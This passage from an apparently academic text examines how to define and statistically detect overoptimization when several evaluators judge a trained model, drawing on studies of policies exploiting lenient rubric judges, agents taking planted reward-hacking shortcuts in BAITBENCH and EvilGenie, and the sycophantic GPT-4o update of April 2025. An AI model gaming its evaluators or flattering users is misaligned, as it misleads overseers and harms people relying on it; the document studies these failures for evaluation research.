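Degree theories need weights, and the admissible set does not supply them. Having no agreed reason to prefer one reference does not justify weighting them all equally. Equal weights also depend on how we count references, so if a developer splits one evaluator into two slightly different versions, the standard they share gets two votes. Reducing the weights of references with correlated errors corrects for this without treating any of them as less credible. If each reference represents a group of people, weighting it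 by the group's size is a political choice about whose standards should count for more.

People who disagree about the weights may still agree that the weighted mean has fallen. If they allow every set of nonnegative weights, it falls under all of them only when every reference falls, which is the all-references definition. If they allow a narrower range, they can agree in more cases. In the running example, assuming the scores share a common scale, the weighted mean falls at c1 if R1 has more than a quarter of the weight, at c2 if R3 has less than half, and at c3 under any weights. Anyone who gives each reference more than a quarter of the weight will therefore find a decline at all three checkpoints.

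## How far the definitions diverge on real models

The running example uses invented scores, and it is easy to choose scores that make the definitions disagree. In practice, the choice of definition matters only if credible evaluators often disagree about real models. The most detailed evidence comes from the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which several judges graded the same responses under two kinds of instructions.

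### Two training judges and a panel of three

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in four separate runs. Two runs used medical questions and two used science questions, with one weak and one strong training judge for each subject. The researchers chose these judges by having candidate models grade responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, then comparing their grades with the majority vote of the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

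GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. Its errors were mostly lenient. It gave credit where the majority gave none on 19.8% of the science criteria, and withheld credit that the majority gave on 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on about 92% of the criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini became the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one.

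Mahmoud and colleagues switched from majority vote to unanimity when measuring exploitation during training. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

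By the end of the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that no panel model marked as met. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 describe the training judge's error in each case. The judge often marked a multi-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only one part, for example by accepting a recommendation without the required explanation. It also gave credit for claims that the response only implied, and for passages that were on the right topic but did not make the required point.

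Two panel models sometimes reject a criterion that the third accepts. When the researchers were choosing a training judge, they counted crediting such a criterion as an error, but it does not count as exploitation, which requires all three models to reject the criterion. Any criterion that all three reject is also rejected by a majority, so the exploitation rate is the lowest that any of the three counting rules could give.

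Mahmoud and colleagues make the stronger claim that the rate is a conservative lower bound on the hacking that people would find. In support, they cite the comparison with medical experts described earlier and a matching one with science experts, each with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels on 100 prompts. Unanimous rejection had a macro-F1 of 80.3 in science, about the same as in medicine.

That is reasonable agreement, but it doesn't establish a lower bound on exploitation, because macro-F1 doesn't show whether the panel's errors are harsh or lenient. If the three models tend to reject the same answers that experts would pass, unanimous rejection overstates exploitation. The comparison also doesn't test the panel on heavily optimized responses, which matter most here, because the experts graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

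GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, level with the panel, so it seems competent enough to be a reference. It is the proxy only because the researchers trained against it.

### Exploitation without decline

The exploitation rate can be high without any decline in a reference score. When the training judge credits a response for a criterion it doesn't meet, the proxy score rises and the panel's score stays the same. The panel's score falls only if the policy stops meeting criteria it used to meet.

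The percentage scores below show how much the two can differ. The panel's score uses the three models' unanimous judgement on each criterion. HealthBench is a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the responses to 1,000 of these conversations.

| | Start | Peak | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, medical, weak judge | 24.6 | 37.9 (step 250) | 36.0 |
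| Panel, science, weak judge | 30.2 | 35.7 (step 250) | 35.3 |
| HealthBench, weak judge | 21.4 | 29.3 (step 200) | 27.7 |
| HealthBench, strong judge | 21.4 | 31.9 (step 350) | 31.6 |

No score ends below its start, so none of these references shows decline if the baseline is the starting policy. The weak medical run fell from its peak by 1.9 points on the panel's score and 1.5 on HealthBench. The HealthBench fall is about a fifth of the earlier gain by these figures, although the paper gives it as a quarter. The weak science run had the highest exploitation rate, yet its panel score ended only about half a point below its peak. Whether a score counts as declining depends on the baseline and the threshold, and a threshold of two points would remove every decline in the table.

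The declines are also small enough that the experiments need repeating, since Mahmoud and colleagues could train only once per setting. Yang and colleagues found a much larger fall of about 22 points on science questions, also after training against GPT-4o-mini. But they used a newer policy model and a different reference judge, trained for longer, and took their test questions from another source. Any of these differences could explain the larger fall, so neither result gives a typical size for the decline.

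The panel's score also depends on how it treats a criterion on which the three models disagree. The rule, called "unanimous consensus", could mean that a criterion earns credit only if all three models accept it, that split criteria are excluded, or that a criterion earns credit unless all three reject it. The last reading would put the unanimous score above the average of the three models. The starting policy's published scores are 24.6% on the unanimous score and 29.2% on the average, where each criterion earns credit in proportion to the number of models that accept it, which is evidence against that reading. These figures come from different sets of prompts, and they don't clearly separate the first two readings.

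If the first reading is right, a disputed criterion earns no credit in the reference score and adds nothing to the exploitation rate. A policy could then swap criteria that everyone accepts for criteria that the panel disputes, and its reference score would fall while its exploitation rate stayed low. Under either reading, the unanimous score combines the three judges' verdicts before any comparison with a baseline, so it can't show how many of the judges' individual scores fell.

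### The same models without the rubric

The exploitation rate detects errors in applying the rubric but not flaws in the rubric itself, because the training judge and the panel use the same one. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such a flaw in the medical run with the strong judge, where exploitation was low. They had the three panel models compare responses from the starting policy and the final checkpoint on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it.

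With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without it, the same models preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. In the version without the rubric, each model rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall score. The averages over the three models were:

| | Starting policy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
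| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward responses for what they include, with 90.2% of the weight on facts, disclaimers or formatting that should be present and only 8.6% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, responses met more of the criteria for including content (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Responses also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations and that they did not test the explanation by changing the rubrics.

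Suppose we admit all six judges, meaning each of the three models with and without the rubric. All three models' overall scores fell without the rubric, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points. With the rubric, the average share of weighted criteria met rose from 29.2% to 42.7%. If it rose for each model, three references declined and three did not, which makes this a split case:

- Under the any-reference definition, the model is overoptimized.
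- Under the all-references definition, it is not.
- Under the majority definition, it is not, because three of six is not more than half.

The majority verdict depends on how we count the references. If we count the three rubric judges as one reference because they share a rubric, scores fell on three of the four references and the model is overoptimized.

A combined reference is no more secure, because its result depends on how the two scores are scaled. The fall of 1.02 points without the rubric is 17% of the distance from 1 to 7, and the rise with the rubric is 13.5 percentage points. If we put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them, the mean falls by a little under 0.02, but a slightly different scaling would make it rise.

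### Which judges belong in the set

Excluding the rubric judges would remove the split, because the three remaining references all declined and every definition then gives the verdict "overoptimized". The reason to exclude them is that they used the same kind of rubric and the same grading instructions as the training judge, so they are independent of its mistakes but not of faults in the rubric.

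This argument is strong for the original rubrics but weaker for rubrics not used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, using the physicians' rubrics. Where both panels reached a majority verdict, the rubric judges preferred the trained model on 487 of 718 prompts, while the judges without a rubric preferred the starting policy on 407. The two panels conflicted less often than before, and the average overall score from the judges without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. The physicians' rubrics also gave more weight to avoiding faults (22.5%), which fits the proposed explanation. But the panels still favored different models, and these rubric judges can't be dismissed on the grounds that they used the training rubric.

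The instructions for the judges without a rubric also favored some qualities over others. These judges had to pay special attention to false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to rate conciseness, on which the trained model lost the most. Few people would object to penalizing false medical claims, but some patients would accept a longer answer if it were more complete. Because the same three models gave opposite verdicts when their instructions changed, much of this disagreement must come from the standards they applied. A fact-check could test whether the loss of factual correctness is real, though.

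### From 21 prompts to more than 363

The prompt-by-prompt results depend on the counting rule. Mahmoud and colleagues first took the majority winner within each panel. Both panels had a winner on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of these (70.4%) the rubric judges chose the trained model while the other panel chose the starting policy. When they instead required all three models in each panel to agree, only 255 prompts remained, and the same conflict appeared on 195 of them (76.5%).

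The conflict seems more common under unanimity only because its rate is calculated over fewer prompts. The researchers left out every prompt on which either panel had no winner, which removed 68 of the 500 prompts under majority vote and 245 under unanimity. As a share of all prompts, the conflict appears on 60.8% under majority vote and 39.0% under unanimity. Dropping a prompt because judges on the same panel disagree also removes some of the split cases needed to compare the definitions.

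The following ranges give a rough comparison of the definitions on single prompts. They were calculated from the paper's published counts and do not appear in the paper. A prompt counts as a failure for a judge if that judge prefers the starting policy's response, and the ranges pool all six judges.

| Judges that must prefer the starting policy | Prompts that count as failures, out of 500 |
|---|---|
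| All six | 21 (4%) |
| At least four | between 51 and 235 (10–47%) |
| At least one | between 363 and 462 (73–92%) |

The first figure is exact because both panels unanimously chose the starting policy on 21 prompts. The last range starts at 363 because a majority of at least one panel chose the starting policy on that many prompts. It ends at 462 because all six judges chose the trained model on the other 38. The ranges are wide because ties and votes within panels are missing, but they do not overlap. For the same model and responses, the failure rate is 4% under the strictest rule for establishing failure and at least 73% under the loosest.

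These rates describe single responses, and a verdict on the whole model can differ from them. They also come from a comparison designed to expose a flaw in rubrics, so they probably show more disagreement than an ordinary panel would.

### Clear cases and borderline ones

Judges that share one set of instructions agree far more often. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) gave seven AI agents small machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that would produce a high public score but poor results on hidden test data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each run involved reward hacking, and they agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs (Cohen's kappa = 0.872).

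Agreement was lower on the task that required the most judgement. Its labels were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably predict more than half of them, and an agent should have reported that there was nothing to learn. The judges had to decide whether a public score somewhat above 50% came from fitting the public labels or from luck. Prasad and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 11.7% of these runs as reward hacking, while GPT-5.4 labelled 21.0%. The two judges still agreed on 86.4% of the runs, but kappa was only 0.52 because it corrects for chance agreement, which is common when both judges usually answer "no".

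Counting the runs that one or both judges labelled as hacking shows what this means for the definitions.

| | Both judges | At least one judge |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,258 runs | 681 (54%) | 755 (60%) |
| The 420 runs on the coin-flip task | 41 (10%) | 96 (23%) |

Requiring one judge instead of two raises the number of failures by about a tenth over all runs, but more than doubles it on the coin-flip task. A developer who reports only the overall agreement would therefore miss most of the definition's effect on borderline cases.

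The two judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed. In a check of 31 runs, chosen mainly for difficulty, the judges agreed with each other on 23 usable cases, and a human annotator disagreed with them on five of these. The sample is too small and selective to give an error rate, but it is a reason to doubt that unanimous verdicts are reliable on difficult cases.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, found a similar contrast with programming problems. Some of their problems were ambiguous because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. With GPT-5 as the judge, they counted one error in 290 submissions to unambiguous problems and four in 18 submissions to ambiguous ones. They add that a reasonable person could defend nearly all of the classifications they marked as wrong on the ambiguous problems. In their most thorough procedure, they used an any-reference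 rule to select runs for a human reviewer, who gave the verdict. A run was selected if any of five judges flagged it, a hidden test failed or a test file had been edited.

All these judges labelled finished runs as acceptable or not, which is different from checking whether a score fell. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports that four judges of the same agent runs differed in severity, and that one, Astra, called many more runs suspicious than the others did. If a judge is equally severe throughout, its severity affects its labels but cancels out when its scores are compared with a baseline, so the judges may disagree less about whether scores fell than their labels suggest.

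### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One disagreement among evaluators had public consequences. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release checks.

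The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement with the user). Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but those tests did not show the combined effect. Similarly, approving each step in the running example did not show where the steps would lead.

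Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the deployment checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

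Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites a New York Times report that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In both accounts, the testers were the reference that disagreed.

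We can apply the definitions by treating the automated evaluations, the A/B test and the expert testers as three references, and counting the testers' unease as a decline from the previous version. Whether the new version counts as overoptimized under each definition then depends on which of the three references are admissible.

| Admissible references | Any-reference | Majority | All-references |
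|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, A/B test and testers | failure | no | no |
| Evaluations and testers | failure | no | no |
| Testers only | failure | failure | failure |

With all three references, only the any-reference definition would have classified the case as a failure before the release. The supervaluationist definition would have left it undecided. The result under a combined score would have depended on the weights, and OpenAI in effect weighted users' reactions more heavily than testers' impressions.

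There was good reason to exclude the A/B test even before the release, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were part of both the new training reward and OpenAI's A/B tests. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, flattery raises the proxy and the reference together. The overlap was only partial, since A/B tests also include side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI doesn't say which measure was decisive. But those other measures may have had a similar weakness. According to The Decoder, the new version won the A/B test because users came back more often, which flattery could also encourage. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post about the withdrawal, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

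Excluding the A/B test does not change any verdict in the table, because one decline out of two is still not a majority. The verdicts change only if the automated evaluations are excluded too. Those evaluations did not share the training signal, as far as OpenAI's account shows, but they were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy, so their results are not evidence that the model was free of it. This gap is easy to see in hindsight, but before the release someone would have had to suspect sycophancy and check whether the evaluations covered it.

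OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, which moves its policy closer to the any-reference definition. The failed update supports that change but can't show how often a lone warning is correct. OpenAI published this account because the release went wrong, and it has had no similar reason to describe updates that worried some testers but caused no trouble.

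## Detecting decline under each definition

A reference's average score comes from a limited sample of prompts, so it can fall between two checkpoints by chance, even if the policy is no worse by that reference's standard. Each definition specifies how many references must decline. A developer needs a statistical test to decide whether that many have declined, and the right test depends on the definition.

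Suppose a reference grades responses to the same 400 prompts at the baseline and at a later checkpoint. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across prompts, the average change has a standard error of 1.5/√400, or 0.075 points. The *null hypothesis* is that the true score fell by no more than the threshold t. The *p-value* is the probability of a fall at least as large as the observed one if the true fall were exactly t. The developer reports a decline if the p-value is at most α, a level chosen beforehand to cap the false alarm rate.

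With t = 0 and α = 5%, the observed fall must be at least 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.12 points. A true fall of 0.12 points would pass this test only half the time, and one of 0.19 points about 80% of the time. This probability of passing is the test's *power*. The proxy's rise also needs checking, but training optimizes the proxy directly, so the rise is usually much larger than the noise.

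### A test for each definition

The any-reference definition calls for a *union-intersection test*. The null hypothesis is that no reference has declined, and a decline on any one of them is enough to reject it, so each added reference raises the chance of a false alarm. Drug trials have the same problem, because most measure several outcomes, or *endpoints*. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the arithmetic for a drug that has no effect. If each endpoint has a 2.5% chance of a falsely favourable result, a trial that needs success on only one of three independent endpoints has about a 7% chance of a false success. With ten endpoints, the chance is about 22%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level α by the number of tests. With three references and α = 5%, rejecting the null hypothesis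 would require at least one p-value of 1.67% or lower.

The appropriate test under the all-references definition is an *intersection-union test*, whose null hypothesis is that at least one reference has not declined. The developer can test every reference at the full α, because a false verdict requires a false alarm from a reference that has not declined, and the probability of that is at most α.

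The FDA treats *co-primary* endpoints in the same way. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. This needs no correction, but it reduces power. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, it has only a 64% chance of success on both. Raising the overall chance back to 80% requires about 90% on each endpoint, which takes a larger trial. The FDA does not accept a looser α of 6% or 7% to make up for the lost power, because the trial must establish each effect.

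Definitions that require r of k references need a *partial conjunction test*, which Benjamini and Heller worked out in 2008. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, explain the method. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, ignore the r − 1 smallest, and test whether the rest contain evidence of any decline. If fewer than r references have really declined, those r − 1 places are enough to hold every real decline, so only chance could make the remaining p-values small. With the Bonferroni correction for the remaining test, the rule is to report a failure if

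(k − r + 1) × p_(r) ≤ α,

where p_(r) is the r-th smallest p-value. Setting r = 1 gives the corrected test for the any-reference definition, and r = k gives the uncorrected test for the all-references definition.

Testing each of three references at the 5% level and reporting a majority decline when two tests are significant can give a false positive rate above 5%. *Replicability Across Multiple Studies* (Bogomolov and Heller, 2023) explains why. Suppose one reference has declined beyond doubt and the other two have not. A false majority then needs only one false alarm from two independent tests, which has a probability of almost 10%. With ten references, only one of which has declined, and a requirement of two significant results, the probability is 37%.

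They also give an example with p-values of 0.00001, 0.2 and 0.4. Fisher's method, another way to combine p-values, gives overwhelming evidence that at least one effect is real (p = 0.00009) but hardly any that at least two are (p = 0.28). Weak results can also add up to stronger evidence under Fisher's method. Three p-values of 0.09 give p = 0.047 for at least two real effects, while the Bonferroni version gives 0.18. But Fisher's method requires independent results, and results from references that grade the same responses are unlikely to be independent. The Bonferroni version works under any dependence, which follows from a more general proof by Wang and Owen.

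A combined reference needs only one test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The FDA warns that a composite endpoint can improve while its most serious component gets worse, so it wants results for every component. In one kidney trial it describes, 52% of the first events were a doubling in the level of a substance in the blood, and 29% were deaths.

All these tests are designed to establish failure, and a test that finds no decline doesn't establish success, because the sample may have been too small. To establish success, the developer has to reverse the null hypothesis, assuming that the reference fell by more than t and looking for evidence against this. This swaps the tests used for the two definitions. Success under the any-reference definition requires every reference to hold steady, so the developer can test each at the full α but loses power. The all-references definition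 now needs a correction for multiple testing, because one steady reference is enough for success.

### Three references and one fact

Suppose three independent references each detect a real decline with probability 0.8 and raise a false alarm with probability 0.1. They all measure the same quality, so either all three scores have really declined or none has. The last column assumes that one checkpoint in ten has really declined.

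| References that must report a decline | Real declines caught | False alarms | Reports of failure that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 27.1% | 29% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 78% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 98% |

A rule that requires only one report misses a decline only if all three references miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. However, most of the declines it reports are false alarms, because healthy checkpoints are much more common than bad ones. The majority rule misses fewer declines and raises fewer false alarms than a single reference, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest.

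These figures depend on there being one shared fact to detect. If the references apply different standards, one score can truly decline while another truly rises, as at c1 and c2 in the running example. With the same error rates, the probabilities of a report of failure are then:

| References that have really declined | Any one must report | Two of three must report | All three must report |
|---|---|---|---|
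| R1 only (c1) | 83.8% | 15.4% | 0.8% |
| R1 and R2 (c2) | 96.4% | 67.2% | 6.4% |

At c1, a report of majority decline is false, and its probability has risen from 2.8% to 15.4%. At c2, a majority has declined, but the rule detects this only 67.2% of the time. The majority rule loses much of its advantage because errors in one reference are no longer offset by the others. If R1's decline at c2 goes undetected, R3 can't make up for it except through a false positive, because R3 has not declined.

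The definition of an error rate must also reflect whether the references share a standard. If they do, a developer can estimate error rates from examples with agreed answers. When references apply different standards, a false alarm means that one reference's measured score fell although its true average, by its own standard, did not. Grading more prompts reduces these false alarms but does not affect a real disagreement between references.

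### How many judges a panel is worth

So far the references have made their mistakes independently, which real judges do not. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* applies to average scores the formula that the study of nine judges used for votes. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance σ²/J_eff, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

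At a correlation of 0.9, for example, three judges count as 3/2.8, or about 1.07.

Measured correlations are lower than that, but they still reduce the effective number of evaluators. *Evaluator Ensembles* found that four reward models from three families provided about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Ignoring this correlation makes weak results look strong. On samples of 100 response pairs, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair as one observation. A developer who combines references should therefore calculate one combined change for each prompt and base the standard error on the number of prompts.

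Using different kinds of judge helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so all 21 together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, and adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges still shared errors when they differed in family, prompt style or training seed.

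Correlated errors also make the definitions perform more similarly. Suppose the three references in the example give one common verdict 90% of the time and judge independently otherwise, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Requiring one report now catches 81.9% of real declines, with 11.7% false alarms. Requiring two reports catches 81.0%, with 9.3% false alarms, and requiring all three catches 77.1%, with 9.0%. The choice of definition hardly matters here because the panel is almost a single reference, so the similar results are little reassurance to a developer.

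The effective number describes the error of an average. It doesn't determine how often every judge is wrong at once, which matters more for the all-references definition. If three judges are each wrong on half the items, and no two judges' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the items or on none.

### The error that scores cannot reveal

Calculating ρ requires knowing the judges' errors, and therefore the right answers. It would be convenient to estimate shared error from the judges' scores alone, but *Evaluator Ensembles* proves that this is impossible. Write judge j's score for a response as

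s_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is the response's quality, b_j is the judge's constant leniency on that prompt, and e_j is an error that depends on the response. Take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero. Replace q with q + h, and every e_j with e_j − h. Each score stays exactly the same because the two changes cancel, but the quality and the shared error are now different.

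Suppose three judges each give a long answer 8 points and a short one 6. The long answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and every judge may add two points for length. Because both explanations predict the same scores, neither a different calculation nor more judges who give those scores could show which is correct.

The same substitution also works for average scores at two checkpoints, though the proof itself covers only responses to one prompt. If training makes responses longer and every reference overrates length, all the scores can rise while quality falls. All three definitions then miss the decline, including the any-reference definition, whose main appeal was that one reference might detect a decline the others miss.

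This argument applies only if there is a fact the judges can get wrong. If everyone who sets the standards really values length, the rise is an improvement by those standards. Shared error is clearest on questions with agreed answers, such as whether a medical claim is true.

### Evidence from outside the panel

Detecting a shared error requires an *anchor*, a measure of quality from outside the panel. The anchor can be the known answer for a maths problem, or a set of tests for a program. Subtracting the anchor's score from each judge's score gives an estimate of that judge's error.

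Subtracting an imperfect anchor's scores adds the anchor's errors to every judge's estimated error, where they look exactly like an error the judges share. In a simulation in *Evaluator Ensembles*, the error of a four-judge average had a true variance of 0.625, but measuring it against one anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626. Using two anchors with independent errors solves this problem. The method subtracts each anchor's scores from the panel's separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of differences over many responses. The anchors' errors cancel out on average, and the estimate in the simulation was 0.623.

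Independent anchors are hard to find outside a simulation. The study compared two reward models from different families that were not on the panel. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Anchors are thus most trustworthy where answers are easiest to check, which is also where references with different standards are least likely to conflict.

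The study also derived a guaranteed limit on how far a panel can overrate the response it selects. On GSM8K, with the known answer as one anchor and a reward model as the other, the limit was too loose to be useful in any of the 855 settings. It was based on 80 pairs of responses, and a useful limit would have needed roughly 100,000.

Another experiment tested whether a larger panel chooses better answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, and panels of up to five reward models selected one. When all five models' scores were averaged, the selected answer was correct on 10% of the test problems, and an available correct answer was missed on another 27%. The full panel selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also overrated its selected answers less, and this effect was much clearer. None of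 the five other selection rules chose detectably better or worse answers than the plain average. Only about 3% of the generated answers were correct, so the comparison provides little evidence about stronger models.

### What agreement and disagreement can certify

*Evaluator Ensembles* defines disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. If J judges differ only in their errors, which have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. This and the variance of the mean's error always add up to σ², so for a given σ², a panel that disagrees less has a less reliable average. With three judges and σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.67 and a variance of 0.33. At a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement drops to 0.07 and the variance rises to 0.93.

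When every reference shows a significant decline, sampling noise is unlikely to be the cause. If the references apply different standards and measure them accurately, the policy has become worse by every one of those standards. Agreement doesn't prove that the references are right about a fact, because they may all have made the same mistake. A rise on every reference also doesn't prove that nothing important got worse.

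If reference evaluators disagree by more than noise can explain, either at least one is wrong or their standards differ, and the scores don't show which. Disagreement doesn't prove that the policy has been overoptimized, or even that the panel's average is poor, because independent errors cause disagreement but largely cancel out when averaged.

Discarding prompts on which the judges disagree can make a test worse, because it removes errors that averaging would have reduced and keeps the confident mistakes that all the judges make.

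### Stopping rules and their cost

A developer who stops training at the first failure stops earliest under the any-reference definition and latest under the all-references definition. Noise can also make the developer stop a healthy run, and this risk grows with each check. Suppose the error rates are those from the example with one shared fact, and the checks are independent.

| References that must report a decline | Healthy runs that pass ten checks | Average checks needed to catch a lasting decline |
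|---|---|---|
| Any one | 4% | 1.01 |
| Two of three | 75% | 1.12 |
| All three | 99% | 1.95 |

The strict rule, which requires all three reports, catches only 51.2% of declines on a single check but 88% within three checks. Waiting for more checks is acceptable if they are frequent and a few more training steps do little harm, but not if the next check comes after the model's release. More checks do not help if a reference is consistently wrong, because it will probably make the same mistake each time.

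A fixed baseline is necessary because a series of steps that each satisfy a majority of references can end in a model that every reference scores lower than the starting one. But because the checks share this baseline, they won't be quite independent. If the baseline's score was high by luck, every later checkpoint will look worse than it is. Grading the baseline on a larger sample reduces this error.

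Retesting is another way to reduce false alarms. Suppose that whenever a reference reports a decline, the developer grades fresh prompts with that same reference and counts the decline only if the reference reports it again. Each reference then catches 64% of real declines and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. Under the any-reference definition, they together catch 95.3% with 3.0% false alarms, compared with 89.6% and 2.8% under the majority rule. Retesting adds only about 10% more grading on a healthy run, because few references report a decline. It also preserves the any-reference definition when standards differ, since no other reference has to confirm the decline.

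The definitions also differ in how many references a developer must consult before reaching a verdict. Under the all-references definition, the developer can stop as soon as one reference shows no decline. On a healthy checkpoint with the error rates above, this takes 1.11 references on average. The majority definition takes 2.18. The any-reference definition takes 2.71, because the checkpoint passes only if every reference shows no decline. Consulting fewer references matters when a good judge costs twenty times as much as the training judge, as in the study by Yang and colleagues.

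Adding judges to a panel is often a poor use of the budget. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing, and that no weighting of the votes could recover the missing information. Money for a sixth similar judge may be better spent on more prompts, a different kind of reference, or an anchor.

Updating the proxy doesn't remove the need for checks. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly collected new preference labels on the latest policy's responses and trained new reward models. Overoptimization decreased, but some remained after four rounds under every design they tried. Their models were small, and they used a larger reward model in place of people to label preferences.

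References need checking during training too, but the check can make a good evaluator look bad. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies evaluators that check only one requirement, such as the format of an answer. Suppose a developer measures how often such an evaluator scores a randomly chosen successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. Once the policy has mastered the format, almost all failures have the right format and a wrong answer. Even a perfect format checker gives these failures the same score as the successes, so it does little better than chance on this measure.

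If a share q of the failures has the right format, the perfect checker's result is 1 − q/2. On GSM8K, this result fell from 0.922 to 0.519, close to guessing, while the policy's success rate more than doubled. Retraining the checker on the latest responses in response to this drop could make it worse, because those responses contain hardly any format errors to learn from. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing an evaluator on the failures it should detect and keeping such failures in the data. Tests of whether a reference is admissible should likewise include faults that the current policy no longer produces.

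### Reporting the count

A developer can avoid committing to one definition by reporting how many references declined. Readers can derive all three verdicts from that count. For example, two out of three is a failure under the any-reference and majority definitions but not under the all-references definition. Readers can't always derive the count from a single verdict, since the any-reference verdict is "failure" at c1, c2 and c3, where the counts are one, two and three. An exploitation rate that requires every outside judge to reject a criterion fails to distinguish the lower counts instead, treating two rejections out of three the same as none.

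The observed count is itself uncertain, but partial conjunction tests give it a lower limit. Bogomolov and Heller describe the procedure, which tests for at least one decline, then at least two, and so on until a test fails. Suppose the p-values from three references are 0.004, 0.02 and 0.30. Using the Bonferroni version at α = 5%:

- At least one decline: 3 × 0.004 = 0.012, which passes.
- At least two declines: 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, which passes.
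- Three declines: 1 × 0.30 = 0.30, which fails.

The developer can report with 95% confidence that at least two references declined. Running several tests requires no extra correction. If n references truly declined, the reported minimum is too high only if the test for at least n + 1 declines passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

A count also doesn't require a common scale. Bogomolov and Heller borrow an absurd example in which one experiment finds that people can levitate nine inches above the ground and another finds zero inches. The average is 4.5 inches, but only one experiment found any levitation. Similarly, a large change on one reference can move a combined score even when no other reference confirms it, and a count shows this lack of confirmation.

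For the reference with a p-value of 0.30, the data establish neither a decline nor stability. A useful report would therefore separate references that declined, references that held steady within the threshold, and references for which the data are unclear. If two references declined, there is an established split only if the third held steady, not if its data are unclear.

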